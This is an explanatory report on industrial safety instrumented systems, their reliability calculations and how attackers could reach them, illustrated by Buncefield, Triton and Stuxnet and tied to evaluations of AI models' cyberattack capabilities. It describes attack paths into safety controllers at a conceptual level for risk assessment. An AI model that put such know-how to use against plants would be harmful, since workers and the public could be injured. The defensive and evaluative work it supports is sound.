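# Safety instrumented systems and physical safeguards in assessments of AI attacks on industrial plants

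## Why access to a control network is not the same as physical harm

An industrial control system is the set of computers, networks, sensors and actuators that runs the physical processes in a plant such as a refinery, power station or waterworks. Because these systems operate valves, pumps and breakers, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to make a tank overflow, wreck a machine or cut off a town's electricity. But the physics of the process, automatic shutdown systems, relief valves or the people on shift may still prevent the harm. How much harm they prevent now matters to AI policy as well as to plant engineers, because AI developers and governments test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and those tests mostly measure what a model can do to computers.

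### How a control system works

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the control loop, the basic unit of a control system. A sensor measures something, such as a temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction.

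The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that continuously repeats a short cycle. According to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a paper on checking PLC programs for errors, the PLC reads all its inputs into memory, runs its program from top to bottom, writes the results to the actuators, handles communications and starts again. One pass typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The program and the machinery are therefore tightly coupled, and *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing PLC software, points out that even a small change to the logic can directly alter the physical process.

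The basic process control system is the ordinary control equipment that keeps a process at its intended operating point. Operators work through a display, the human-machine interface, which shows readings, trends and alarms and lets them change set points. They therefore see much of the plant through the same system that controls it. Hazardous plants usually add a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and final elements (the valves or switches that act on the process) that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit.

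In *Consider the consequences*, Wyman (2017), a control engineer at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, places the end of the digital part at the controller's outputs and notes that every command with a physical effect, good or bad, has to pass through them. Beyond the outputs there is only a signal in a wire, and someone watching the wire to a refinery pump could not tell whether a lawn-sprinkler timer or a room full of computers was switching it. An intruder on the network can study the displays and the controller's program, but these do not show how engineers built the circuit past the output. That circuit may include a pressure switch that is wired straight to the motor and appears on no screen.

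### A reactor that loses its cooling

Suppose two chemicals react in a steel vessel and give off heat. A pump feeds one of them in slowly, and cooling water carries the heat away. A PLC reads the temperature and keeps it steady by adjusting the cooling-water valve, but then the cooling stops.

Thermal runaway begins when the reaction generates heat faster than the vessel can lose it, according to guidance on reaction hazards from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explains that the runaway accelerates because heat removal rises only linearly with temperature, while heat production can rise exponentially. Once heat production exceeds heat removal, each further degree widens the gap. HSE adds that the major hazard may be the pressure that builds up with the temperature, rather than the temperature itself, because the pressure can burst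 the vessel.

A barrier is any device, system or human action that can stop such a chain of events before harm occurs. This reactor has three, each set to act at a higher pressure than the one before:

- An alarm sounds at the operator's display, and the operator restores the cooling or stops the feed by hand.
- An automatic high-pressure trip closes the feed valve without waiting for anyone. A trip is an automatic shutdown, or move to a safe state, by a protective system; here the SIS performs it.
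- A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and vents the vessel.

(The trip can work here because the feed is gradual. If the vessel already held everything it needed to react, closing a feed valve would do little, and the designers would have to turn to other measures on HSE's list, such as emergency cooling or a quench system.)

Accidents of this kind happen without any attacker. On 19 December 2007, T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive when operators reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later, the reactor burst. The explosion killed four employees and threw debris up to a mile, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009). The Board's chemists found that a second, unwanted reaction began above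 390°F, only slightly higher than the normal production temperature. According to the safety site H2tools, the cooling system had no backup and nobody had sized the relief valve for a runaway reaction.

In November 2024, a runaway reaction at a caramel colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, raised the pressure beyond what the relief system could handle, and the explosion killed two workers (AIHA, *CSB: Runaway Reaction Led to Fatal 2024 Explosion at Kentucky Facility*, 2026). A relief valve on a drawing is therefore little evidence that a plant is protected, because the valve also has to be the right one for the event.

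### Five stages from intrusion to harm

An attack that ends with this vessel bursting would normally pass through five stages.

1. **Access.** The intruder can communicate with or log in to a system. Nothing physical has happened.
2. **Control of equipment.** The intruder can make a device act, for instance the cooling-water valve.
3. **Process effect.** A measured quantity in the process changes, whether or not the change does harm. The reactor warms up.
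4. **Demand on barriers.** The change goes far enough that a barrier has to act. Pressure reaches the alarm level, then perhaps the trip level, then the relief valve's setting.
5. **Physical consequence.** The event causes injury, equipment damage, an environmental release or the loss of an essential service.

Havex, a family of malware that spied on industrial sites, illustrates the gap between access and control of equipment. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, report that it gathered information from thousands of sites over at least three years, but they knew of no documented physical attack that followed. Their paper divides industrial attacks into an intrusion, which resembles ordinary espionage, and a separate effort to develop, test and deliver something that affects the plant. Much of the difficulty lies in that second effort. The gap also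 depends on the control system's architecture. Wyman observes that in traditional designs the operators' supervisory computers are easier to reach and exploit than the controllers beneath them, and the controllers will generally keep the process running if the supervisory layer fails. However, Wyman also notes that most control protocols do not check who is sending a command, so in a badly arranged plant the step from access to control may be short.

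An attacker who controls a device may still not control the process. The reactor may be idle, an operator may have put the cooling valve in manual, or a second cooling circuit may take up the load. Assante and Lee consider it significantly easier to disrupt a control system than to manipulate a process in a designed way, which requires close knowledge of the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety system. Their example of an attack that achieved such manipulation is Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Investigators believe its makers collected data for years, until they knew the control system about as well as the people who ran it. Stuxnet is evidence that attackers can turn access into physical damage, but also that doing so took extensive preparation at the time.

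A process effect may also never become a demand on a safety barrier. Suppose the cooling drops for a minute and the temperature climbs two degrees. If the vessel can still lose heat faster than the reaction makes it, the temperature comes back down and no barrier needs to act. Wyman recounts an operator's joke that an attacker could hardly do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done. The joke fairly reflects how much error a plant can tolerate, since operators make mistakes all the time and the usual result is an overfilled tank or a spoiled batch. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because honest mistakes are not aimed at the weakest part of the plant and the people who make them generally try to correct them.

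Finally, a demand becomes a physical consequence only if all the barriers fail. In the reactor, the operator can respond to the alarm and stop the feed in time, the trip can close the valve, or the relief valve can vent the vessel faster than the reaction pressurises it. Any one of these is enough. (Venting has its own hazards if the contents are toxic or flammable, so HSE discusses catchpots and scrubbers to deal with what comes out.) An intruder's access to the three barriers differs, because the alarm depends on the control system and its display, the trip depends on digital logic that may or may not be connected to the rest of the plant, and the relief valve's spring has no digital connection.

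The stages need not come in this order, because an attacker can target a barrier first. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *ICS Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, a post by the engineer Nikhil Kapoor, notes that a cyberattack can disable a protective measure without starting the dangerous event. The next ordinary upset can then cause the harm. In the reactor, the attacker would disable the trip, and a cooling pump would fail of old age some weeks later. Process readings would not change in the meantime, so anyone watching only for process effects would see nothing wrong.

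### What an assessment of an AI model asks

An AI cyber capability assessment tests what a model could do, alone or in someone's hands, to attack computer systems. Developers and government bodies run these assessments to learn about a danger early enough to act, for example by adding safeguards to the model or warning defenders. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual forms. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden token, while quizzes test its security knowledge. Uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's performance. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that take many steps to compromise, and forecasting studies try to predict the effect on real attacks.

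Researchers at Google DeepMind warn that a high score on such a test is not enough for a defender to decide what to do. They propose measuring how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at each step of an attack, which is a real improvement on a score alone. However, the steps come from general computer security, where the last one is called "actions on objectives". In an attack on an industrial plant, nearly everything after access would have to fall under that one step.

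Whether a model can break into a plant's control network depends on the model and the network, but whether it can cause physical harm also depends on the chemistry in the vessel, the size of the relief valve and whether operators are alert. Two plants might have identical networks and reactors, but only one might have a relief valve that can handle a runaway reaction. A model that breaks into both would get the same access score at each, even though workers would be in much more danger at the plant without an adequate valve.

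A test with an industrial setting may not test a model's ability to attack industrial systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that this Anthropic model could not finish "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial systems, but the institute cautioned that the model had got stuck in the office-computing part. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither result alone shows whether anyone would have been hurt.

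There is still a case for testing whether a model can gain access. Access is far easier to test than physical harm, and a remote attack requires it, so a model that cannot get in is limited in the harm it can do by that route. This argument was strongest when models were poor at intrusion. As they improve, access tests rule out less harm, and assessments have to rely more on evidence about the later stages of an attack.

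Process safety engineers, by contrast, start with the consequences. Kapoor first settles which systems and devices to review, then works out the worst consequence that could follow if one of them were lost or compromised by an attacker, and only later gives credit for safeguards, such as an independent SIS, that would still prevent it. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, traces this difference in approach to two meanings of "safety". AI safety mainly concerns whether the actor, in this case the model, is reliable and hard to misuse. Process safety engineers assume that any actor can go wrong and examine whether the plant would still stay within its limits. Koelemij is chiefly concerned with AI that companies put in charge of their own plants, but the reasoning also applies to AI used by an attacker, since a runaway reaction follows the same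 course regardless of who or what closed the valve.

### When the safe state is itself a loss

If the reactor's trip works, the feed valve closes, the pressure stops rising and no one is hurt. The company loses a batch and some production time, so the harm is financial rather than physical, though it can be large. Dragos, an industrial security firm, describes a Saudi Arabian company that lost production when malware on its safety controller caused a shutdown, and puts the cost of downtime in such plants at roughly $9 million a day.

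The distinction is less reassuring for a power station or a waterworks, because a safe shutdown there interrupts an essential service. According to NIST, the loss of a single large generating unit can unbalance a grid and set off cascading failures, with blackouts that reach refineries, water treatment works and pipelines. This could happen even if every protective device worked as intended.

Wyman recounts that in December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to close to 225,000 people in Ukraine, for up to six hours, by opening circuit breakers and taking other malicious actions. An open breaker is a safe state for the equipment behind it, but the harm here was the loss of power to customers, which a relief valve or a high-pressure trip would have done nothing to prevent. An assessment that counted every safe shutdown as a defeated attack would count this outage as a success for the defenders.

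## How a safety instrumented system works and how its reliability is calculated

The reactor's high-pressure trip, which closes the feed valve, is a safety function: one specific action of a safety instrumented system. A large plant may have several hundred safety functions. Each has a required reliability, and engineers use a short calculation to check that the design meets it. The result also matters for assessing attacks, because a trip sometimes fails even when no attacker has tampered with it.

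### From the sensor to the valve

*Using Process Historian Data to Understand and Assure Barriers* (Downes and Goteti, 2018) describes a safety function that protects a distillation column at a Honeywell chemical plant from high pressure. A steam-heated reboiler boils the liquid at the bottom of the column, and a fault in the ordinary pressure control could let the pressure climb. The control system normally holds the column at about half the vessel's maximum allowable pressure, and an alarm sounds if the pressure rises slightly above that level. At 78% of the maximum, the safety function cuts off the heat. At 89%, a relief valve vents the column to a scrubber.

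The function has three parts. A pressure transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal. A logic solver, usually a PLC built for safety duty, compares the signal with the trip limit. The final element is a valve that shuts off the heat. HSE also counts utilities the function needs, such as power or compressed air, as part of the safety system.

Most shutdown valves of this kind close when they lose energy. In normal operation, the logic solver sends a current to a small solenoid valve, which keeps compressed air on the shutdown valve's actuator, and the air holds the valve open against a spring. To trip, the logic solver cuts the current, the solenoid vents the air and the spring pushes the valve shut. A broken wire, a power cut or a lost air supply has the same effect. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip design, and it means that many faults stop production but don't leave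 the plant unprotected. It does not protect against a solenoid that fails to vent or a valve that has seized. Some functions, such as those that start a fire-water spray, often need power to act, so a power cut can disable them.

### Voting between sensors

With only one transmitter, a reading stuck at a normal value can prevent a needed trip, and a falsely high reading can shut down a plant that is running normally. Engineers therefore often install several transmitters and set how many must read past the trip limit before the logic solver triggers a trip.

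In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either transmitter can trip the plant. Both have to fail before the function misses a real event, but a false reading from either can stop production. Two-out-of-two voting requires both transmitters to signal a trip, so one faulty transmitter cannot cause a false trip but can block a real one. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates either kind of fault in one transmitter, but requires buying and maintaining a third device.

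False trips can be costly. Honeywell used pairs of analysers in a one-out-of-two arrangement to detect leaks in heat exchangers. Downes and Goteti report that six analysers activated 30 times in five weeks, and that checks after each activation found no leak, so the engineers had to look for another solution. A function that trips this often also gives operators a reason to bypass it, so it may provide less protection in practice than its design suggests.

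### The probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a barrier does not work when the process needs it. Two international standards use this probability to grade safety functions. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. The grades are safety integrity levels (SILs):

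| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. In either case, the SIL applies to the whole function, so a trip with a logic solver certified for SIL 3 does not reach SIL 3 if its valve is unreliable.

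The usual calculation starts from failures that would stop the function from working and that nobody notices at the time. The standards call them dangerous undetected failures. Suppose they occur in a single channel (one set of equipment with no backup) at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that the channel has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when that product is small. Every T hours, technicians test the channel and repair whatever they find. The chance of a hidden failure therefore climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand could come at any point in between, so the relevant figure is the average, which is half the peak:

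Probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

For example, if equipment fails at a rate of 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once per century, and is tested every year (8,760 hours), λT is about 0.01 and the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.005. The function would fail on roughly one demand in 200, which puts it in SIL 2. If the plant tested the same equipment only every four years, the average probability would be about 0.02 and the function would drop to SIL 1.

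HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this formula and adds the results for the sensor, the logic solver and the final element to get the figure for the whole function. The approximation holds only if repairs are quick, demands are much rarer than tests, and the failure rate is constant. Dan and Liu (2024), in *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes*, warn that the failure rate may not be constant for undersea valves that deteriorate in harsh conditions. If it rises with age, the calculation will make old equipment look more reliable than it is.

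### What tests find and miss

Automatic checks called diagnostics detect some failures as they happen. For example, if a transmitter's signal drops to zero, the logic solver can recognise the fault at once and raise an alarm or trip. A transmitter frozen at a plausible value is harder to detect, though at Honeywell a comparison with a second transmitter exposed one. Failures that diagnostics miss are left for proof tests, in which technicians check that the function still works.

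The formula holds only if the test finds every hidden failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons why it may not. A full test would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Technicians cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing themselves to pressure or toxic material. Some kinds of failure have no direct test, and sometimes the test method is too weak.

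Fully closing a shutdown valve stops the plant, so operators may instead test it by moving it part of the way. This proves that the valve is not stuck, but not that it would seal. In an illustrative HSE example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures per year and a full test every four years, so its probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Partial tests every three months can find failures that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, which lowers the probability to 0.015. The remaining failures can go undetected for up to four years and contribute 0.014, so even hourly partial tests would not bring the valve into SIL 2.

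### Bypasses

A bypass deliberately suspends a safety function while the plant keeps running. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes the rules at Total's Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Staff there may bypass a function to test or repair it, to keep the plant running after confirming that an instrument is faulty, or to get through a start-up in which some readings are naturally outside their limits. They may never bypass a function during an upset whose cause they do not know. A bypass needs further approval to last longer than 60 hours. While it is in place, operators take extra precautions, such as continuously watching a tank's level as it fills.

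One such sixty-hour bypass a year would disable the function for 0.7% of the time, which is more than the 0.5% chance of hidden failure in the worked example. This would more than double the function's unavailability and lower it from SIL 2 to SIL 1, unless the extra precautions made up the difference.

Operators sometimes bypass a trip without approval. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a 2017 accident in which the process flow through a refinery furnace stopped while the burners kept firing. A tube overheated and ruptured, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid escaped and burned inside the furnace, though nobody was hurt. The operators had bypassed the low-flow trip with manual switches. The company had already recognised the danger and programmed a bypass that ended automatically after five minutes, but it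 left the old switches in place. Operators thought five minutes was too short and kept using the switches outside the approval procedure.

### Why two sensors are less than twice as good as they look

If two fully independent transmitters each have a 0.005 chance of failing on demand, a one-out-of-two arrangement of them has a 0.000033 chance of failing. *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) gives the formula for this arrangement as λ²T²/3, which is the average of (λt)² over the test interval. Multiplying the two individual chances gives 0.000025, which is slightly too low because it doesn't account for both transmitters being most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the next test.

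The larger error is to treat the transmitters as independent. They may come from the same factory and be exposed to the same cold, and the same technician may calibrate both wrongly. When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They usually model it with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If each transmitter has a failure rate of λ, the pair behaves roughly like two independent devices, each with a failure rate of (1 − β)λ, plus a shared device with a failure rate of βλ whose failure disables both.

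Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β for oil and gas equipment. With staff from six installations, they went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications from the previous three to four years and sorted the failures by cause. They suggest 15% for process transmitters, where an industry handbook had given 6%, and 12% for shutdown valves, where it had given 5%. Applied to the transmitter in the worked example, these values give:

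| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 0.005 | – |
| Two, fully independent | 0.000033 | 150 times |
| Two, with β of 6% | 0.00033 | 15 times |
| Two, with β of 15% | 0.00077 | 6.5 times |

In the last row, the shared failures alone contribute 0.00075. A third transmitter of the same type would hardly help, since the shared cause would disable it too. Common-cause failure also makes the choice of voting less important for missed trips. Without it, two-out-of-three voting is three times as likely as one-out-of-two to miss a demand, because the failure of any of three pairs of transmitters is enough. With a β of 15%, the probability of a missed demand is about 0.0008 for both, so a plant can use two-out-of-three voting to avoid most false trips with little loss of safety.

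These values of β are rough. For shutdown valves, three ways of estimating it from the same data gave 24%, 10% and 16%, and values for individual installations ranged from 5% to 40%. The causes the reviewers found were ordinary. Eleven valves failed to close because someone had installed a type that opens on loss of power where the plant needed one that closes. Nineteen closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. In either case, a second valve of the same type would have added almost no protection.

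### How often safety functions fail in practice

In the same review, Hauge and colleagues counted 44 dangerous undetected failures of pressure transmitters in 32 million operating hours, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is close to the rate in the worked example. For shutdown valves they counted 279 in 25 million hours, a rate about eight times higher. With yearly testing, the valve alone would have a probability of failure on demand of nearly 0.05, so a function with one transmitter and one such valve would reach only SIL 1. In more than half of the valve failures, the valve closed too slowly, which may not matter in a given emergency. If only outright failures to close are counted, the valve's probability of failure on demand is still around 0.02.

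More recent figures come from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, which collects routine test results from oil and gas operators. In 2025, 70 facilities ran an average of 12 closing tests each on riser shutdown valves, which can seal off the pipe between the seabed and the platform. The mean failure share was 1.3%, against an industry norm of 1%. This mean counts each facility equally, however few tests it ran. Results varied widely, and six facilities were above the norm. Fire detectors at 73 facilities failed 0.2% of tests. Tests take place at the end of the interval, when a hidden failure is most likely, so on the simple model the average probability of failure on demand would be about half the share of failed tests. Havtil also found that several facilities were behind schedule on safety-critical preventive maintenance. If the overdue work includes proof tests, the test interval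 T in the formula is longer in practice than in the design.

Field data on bypasses are scarcer. At Honeywell, Downes and Goteti checked ten similar columns over three and a half years and found about 24 hours of bypass, so the functions were available more than 99.9% of the time. Every function also passed its tests, and they infer from this that the functions met their SIL 2 target. The record is encouraging but too short to prove that. With no failures in 35 function-years, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.09 per year at 95% confidence, which would mean only SIL 1 with yearly tests. The columns were also in new units at a company that was monitoring them closely.

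Records of how safety functions respond to real demands may be even worse. *Ethylene Plant Case Studies* (Miller, 2025), a consultant's review of 20 safety functions on one compressor, found 17 demands in the automatic event log but only two in the manual records. Nobody had set up the automatic log to record when a function failed to act.

### Buncefield, 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London. Shortly after 3 a.m., the tank's level gauge stuck, so the reading on the control-room screen stopped rising while petrol kept coming in. All three level alarms took their reading from that gauge, so none sounded. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011) by the Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major hazards in England and Wales.

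The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which was meant to close the incoming valves and sound a final alarm whatever the gauge read, but it did not work. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37 a.m., and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. The explosion just after 6 a.m. injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a test lever. After each test, a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, because the lever disabled the switch in its lower position. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. They did not fit it, so after a test the lever could be left down or fall by itself. A proof test at Buncefield could therefore cause a hidden failure, whereas the formula treats each test as resetting the chance of one to zero.

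The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. In April 2004, staff knew that the tank's previous switch was not working, but the tank stayed in use for almost three months until they fitted a new one. That is nearly a quarter of a year without protection, which would far outweigh a calculated figure of 0.005. A neighbouring tank had run without a working switch for at least nine months. The Competent Authority points out that the depot depended more on the switch because of trouble with the gauge, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of service.

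### Reliability is not resistance to attack

The missing padlock was a systematic failure, which is one caused by a mistake in design, installation or operation. A random failure happens when a component wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 deal with both. The probability calculation mainly covers random hardware failure, while requirements on design, testing, competence and change management are meant to limit systematic failure. A plant's owner can therefore learn a good deal about accidents from a SIL, provided that the plant keeps to those requirements.

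The calculated probability of failure does not measure resistance to an intelligent attacker. The calculation averages over failures that occur independently of when the process needs protection, whereas an attacker who can change the safety logic could disable a function just before causing the demand. The probability of failure would then be close to 1, regardless of the certified rating, but it would stay at 0.005 if the attacker could not reach the function. Voting also offers little defence if the same altered program processes the signals from all three transmitters. A SIL 3 function that engineers can reprogram over the plant network may be much easier to defeat than a SIL 1 function with no digital connection.

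## How attackers can reach a safety system, and what happened in the Triton case

Whether an attacker can disable a safety function depends largely on what that function shares with the rest of the plant. If a reactor's high-pressure trip has its own transmitter, controller, network and programming computer, an intruder in the ordinary control system can do little to it. Many plants share some of these between the two systems to save money and give operators useful information.

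### Four kinds of independence

A safety function with its own sensors and valves can still work when the control system's instruments fail or give false readings. Buncefield's three level alarms lacked this independence because they all relied on the gauge that stuck. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), some plants pass sensor data in both directions between ordinary controllers and safety controllers. An attacker who takes over an ordinary controller can falsify any reading that a safety trip receives through it.

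A dedicated transmitter may also be exposed if it is a smart instrument, which contains a small computer that technicians configure digitally. *Cyber-Related Process Hazard Analysis* (ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, 2020), by an industry analyst and a security expert at Shell, warns that an unauthorised change to an instrument's settings can make a safety function inoperable. The change could come from the central software that manages the plant's instruments, and the safety controller would then run the correct program using an incorrect measurement.

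With separate logic, one controller runs the process and another runs the safety program. Integrated control-and-safety products weaken this separation when the two share hardware or software. Even separate controllers can have the same flaw if a manufacturer built both from the same components. In *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, StJohn-Green explains that plant engineers may not know about the flaw because they treat a controller as a finished building block, and the controller's designers treat its chips and software libraries the same way. The effect of a shared flaw resembles a common-cause failure, except that an attacker can search for the flaw and exploit it in both controllers at once.

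Dragos reports that many plants also put their control and safety systems on the same network, which saves wiring and support costs but lets an intruder on the control network attack the safety controllers directly. If engineers can log in to the control network from their office computers for remote maintenance, an attacker outside the plant with a stolen password can follow the same route. Dragos also warns that safety equipment often has more connections than its operators know about.

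Engineering tools and staff credentials are easier to overlook. Engineers write and load a safety controller's program from a workstation, so whoever controls the workstation may be able to change the program. Even if a plant keeps its safety sensors, controllers and network equipment separate from the ordinary control system, it can still expose its safety functions if the safety workstation accepts remote logins and uses the same password as the ordinary system.

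### What an attacker can do with a safety system

A false trip is the easiest result for an attacker to produce, and it would make the reactor's owner lose a batch. Dragos considers a plant shutdown the most likely outcome of tampering with a safety system, because almost any noticeable change can cause one. Even without a trip, operators who see an unexplained safety fault may stop the plant while they investigate.

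An attacker might instead alter the safety system's program so that it fails to trip when it should. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cyber-emergency team, explains in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) that degrading a safety system will not make a healthy process misbehave, so harm can occur only if the process also reaches a condition that requires a trip.

Suppose the reactor's pressure reaches the trip level once every ten years on average, and an attacker disables the trip for a month. The chance that the pressure reaches that level during the month is about 0.8%, and the relief valve may still relieve the pressure. If the trip had been working, with a failure rate of one in 200, the chance that the pressure would reach that level and the trip would fail would have been about 0.004%. Disabling the trip makes this 200 times more likely, but it is still unlikely unless the attacker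 can also stop the cooling. In StJohn-Green's example, a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow has to compromise both the control system and the safety system.

Finally, an attacker could use the safety system itself to create the hazard. This would be difficult with the reactor's trip, which can only close the feed valve, and closing that valve is always safe. But some protective systems can also close an outlet valve, which can raise the pressure if done at the wrong moment. An attacker who does this needs no separate fault in the process, so ICS-CERT's reassurance does not apply.

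To cause damage deliberately, an attacker needs the close knowledge of the plant that Assante and Lee describe. According to Dragos, this includes knowing where the process would run out of control if a protective function were removed, with no other physical safeguard to stop it. Dragos doubted in 2017 that anyone could learn this through network espionage alone.

### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

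Triton, also known as Trisis or HatMan, is malware that attackers installed in 2017 on safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, protected systems such as burner management and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

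Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The attackers entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation in the ordinary control system. Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were separate hardware, but they were connected to this workstation, so an intruder could reach them through the ordinary control system.

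On 2 June, the attackers installed an early version of Triton on one safety controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut down the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller at the plant and then in their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual, according to an investigation by E&E News. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week, while the attackers still had access.

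A second shutdown followed at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, when six infected controllers tripped. The engineers in the control room saw nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators looked further and found the malware. Operations resumed on 14 August.

The controllers tripped because a self-check failed. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results, so that a fault in one does not cause a wrong decision. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, found that a check of the program code across these processors had failed, and that some controllers had entered a "failed safe state" and stopped the process, according to CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) and Idaho National Laboratory. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems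 (ICS)* (2022) attributes the failure to bugs in Triton.

This is good evidence that fail-safe design can limit an attack nobody planned for, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a better-written version of the same attack. Engineers designed the self-check to detect hardware faults, and it happened to catch Triton because the malware had bugs. ICS-CERT saw no reason to assume that those bugs remained unfixed.

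The controllers have a physical key switch that could have made the attack much harder, because nobody can load a new program while it is in the "run" position. According to E&E News, the attackers could overwrite only those controllers that staff had left in "program" mode. Dark Reading's summary of the later US indictment also says that some controllers needed a turn of the key first, while others were already in program mode. The controllers raised alarms about being in program mode, but operators dismissed them because the plant's procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. Turning the key back afterwards would not have locked the attackers out, since ICS-CERT found that Triton, once installed, accepts their commands at any key position.

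The attack caused financial losses but no physical damage or reported injuries. Idaho National Laboratory estimates the lost revenue at $938,000. That looks low for ten days' downtime at a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day. Accounts differ on whether all or only part of the complex stopped. The attackers had access to the safety controllers and some control over them, but the refinery stopped without any known hazardous condition that required its safety barriers to act.

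### What the attackers wanted

Triton's capability is better established than its purpose. ICS-CERT's analysis showed that the malware could read and change a safety controller's memory and run new code there, and the FBI concluded that the malware's design gave attackers complete remote control of the safety system. That control would have been enough to stop the system from acting in an emergency.

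US prosecutors allege that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. The release notes that an indictment is merely an allegation. Mandiant, the FireEye division that responded to the incident, was more cautious. It had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

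The attackers probably wanted more than a shutdown. They had already caused one in June, and afterwards they stayed hidden and kept working. Dragos points out that causing a false trip takes far less knowledge than the attackers appear to have gathered. StJohn-Green argues that an adversary would put this much effort into an attack only to achieve something larger, such as a major accident.

But that does not show that the attackers had planned an explosion, let alone set a date for one. E&E News reports that they apparently meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, and that their final goal is unknown. A commentary on the SANS security-training site suggests that Triton was meant to support a second piece of malware that would have pushed the process into a dangerous state, or that Petro Rabigh was only a place to test Triton. Dragos did not have the separate files that contained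 the replacement safety logic, and could not determine what the safety effects would have been.

The second tool may not have needed to be elaborate. Investigators told E&E News that the attackers had also breached the control system and could have taken over the rest of the plant. If so, they could probably have created a demand on the safety system themselves. According to the FBI, the attackers got back into a file server after the August shutdown and collected information on how the plant had responded. That information would have been useful for another attempt at Petro Rabigh or another plant.

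### A protection system turned against centrifuges

Ten years earlier, an early version of Stuxnet interfered with a protection system in a different way. The security company Symantec named this version Stuxnet 0.5 and found that it dated from November 2007 or earlier and was in development as early as November 2005. It closed valves at Natanz, while the better-known later version changed the speed of the centrifuges.

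Natanz enriched uranium in cascades, groups of centrifuges that pass gas from one to the next. When a centrifuge crashes, the pulse of gas it releases can destroy others. The plant therefore had an emergency system that used vibration sensors to detect a likely crash and fast-acting valves to isolate the centrifuge within milliseconds, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*. The system was meant to keep a troubled process going as well as to protect equipment, so it was not a typical SIS.

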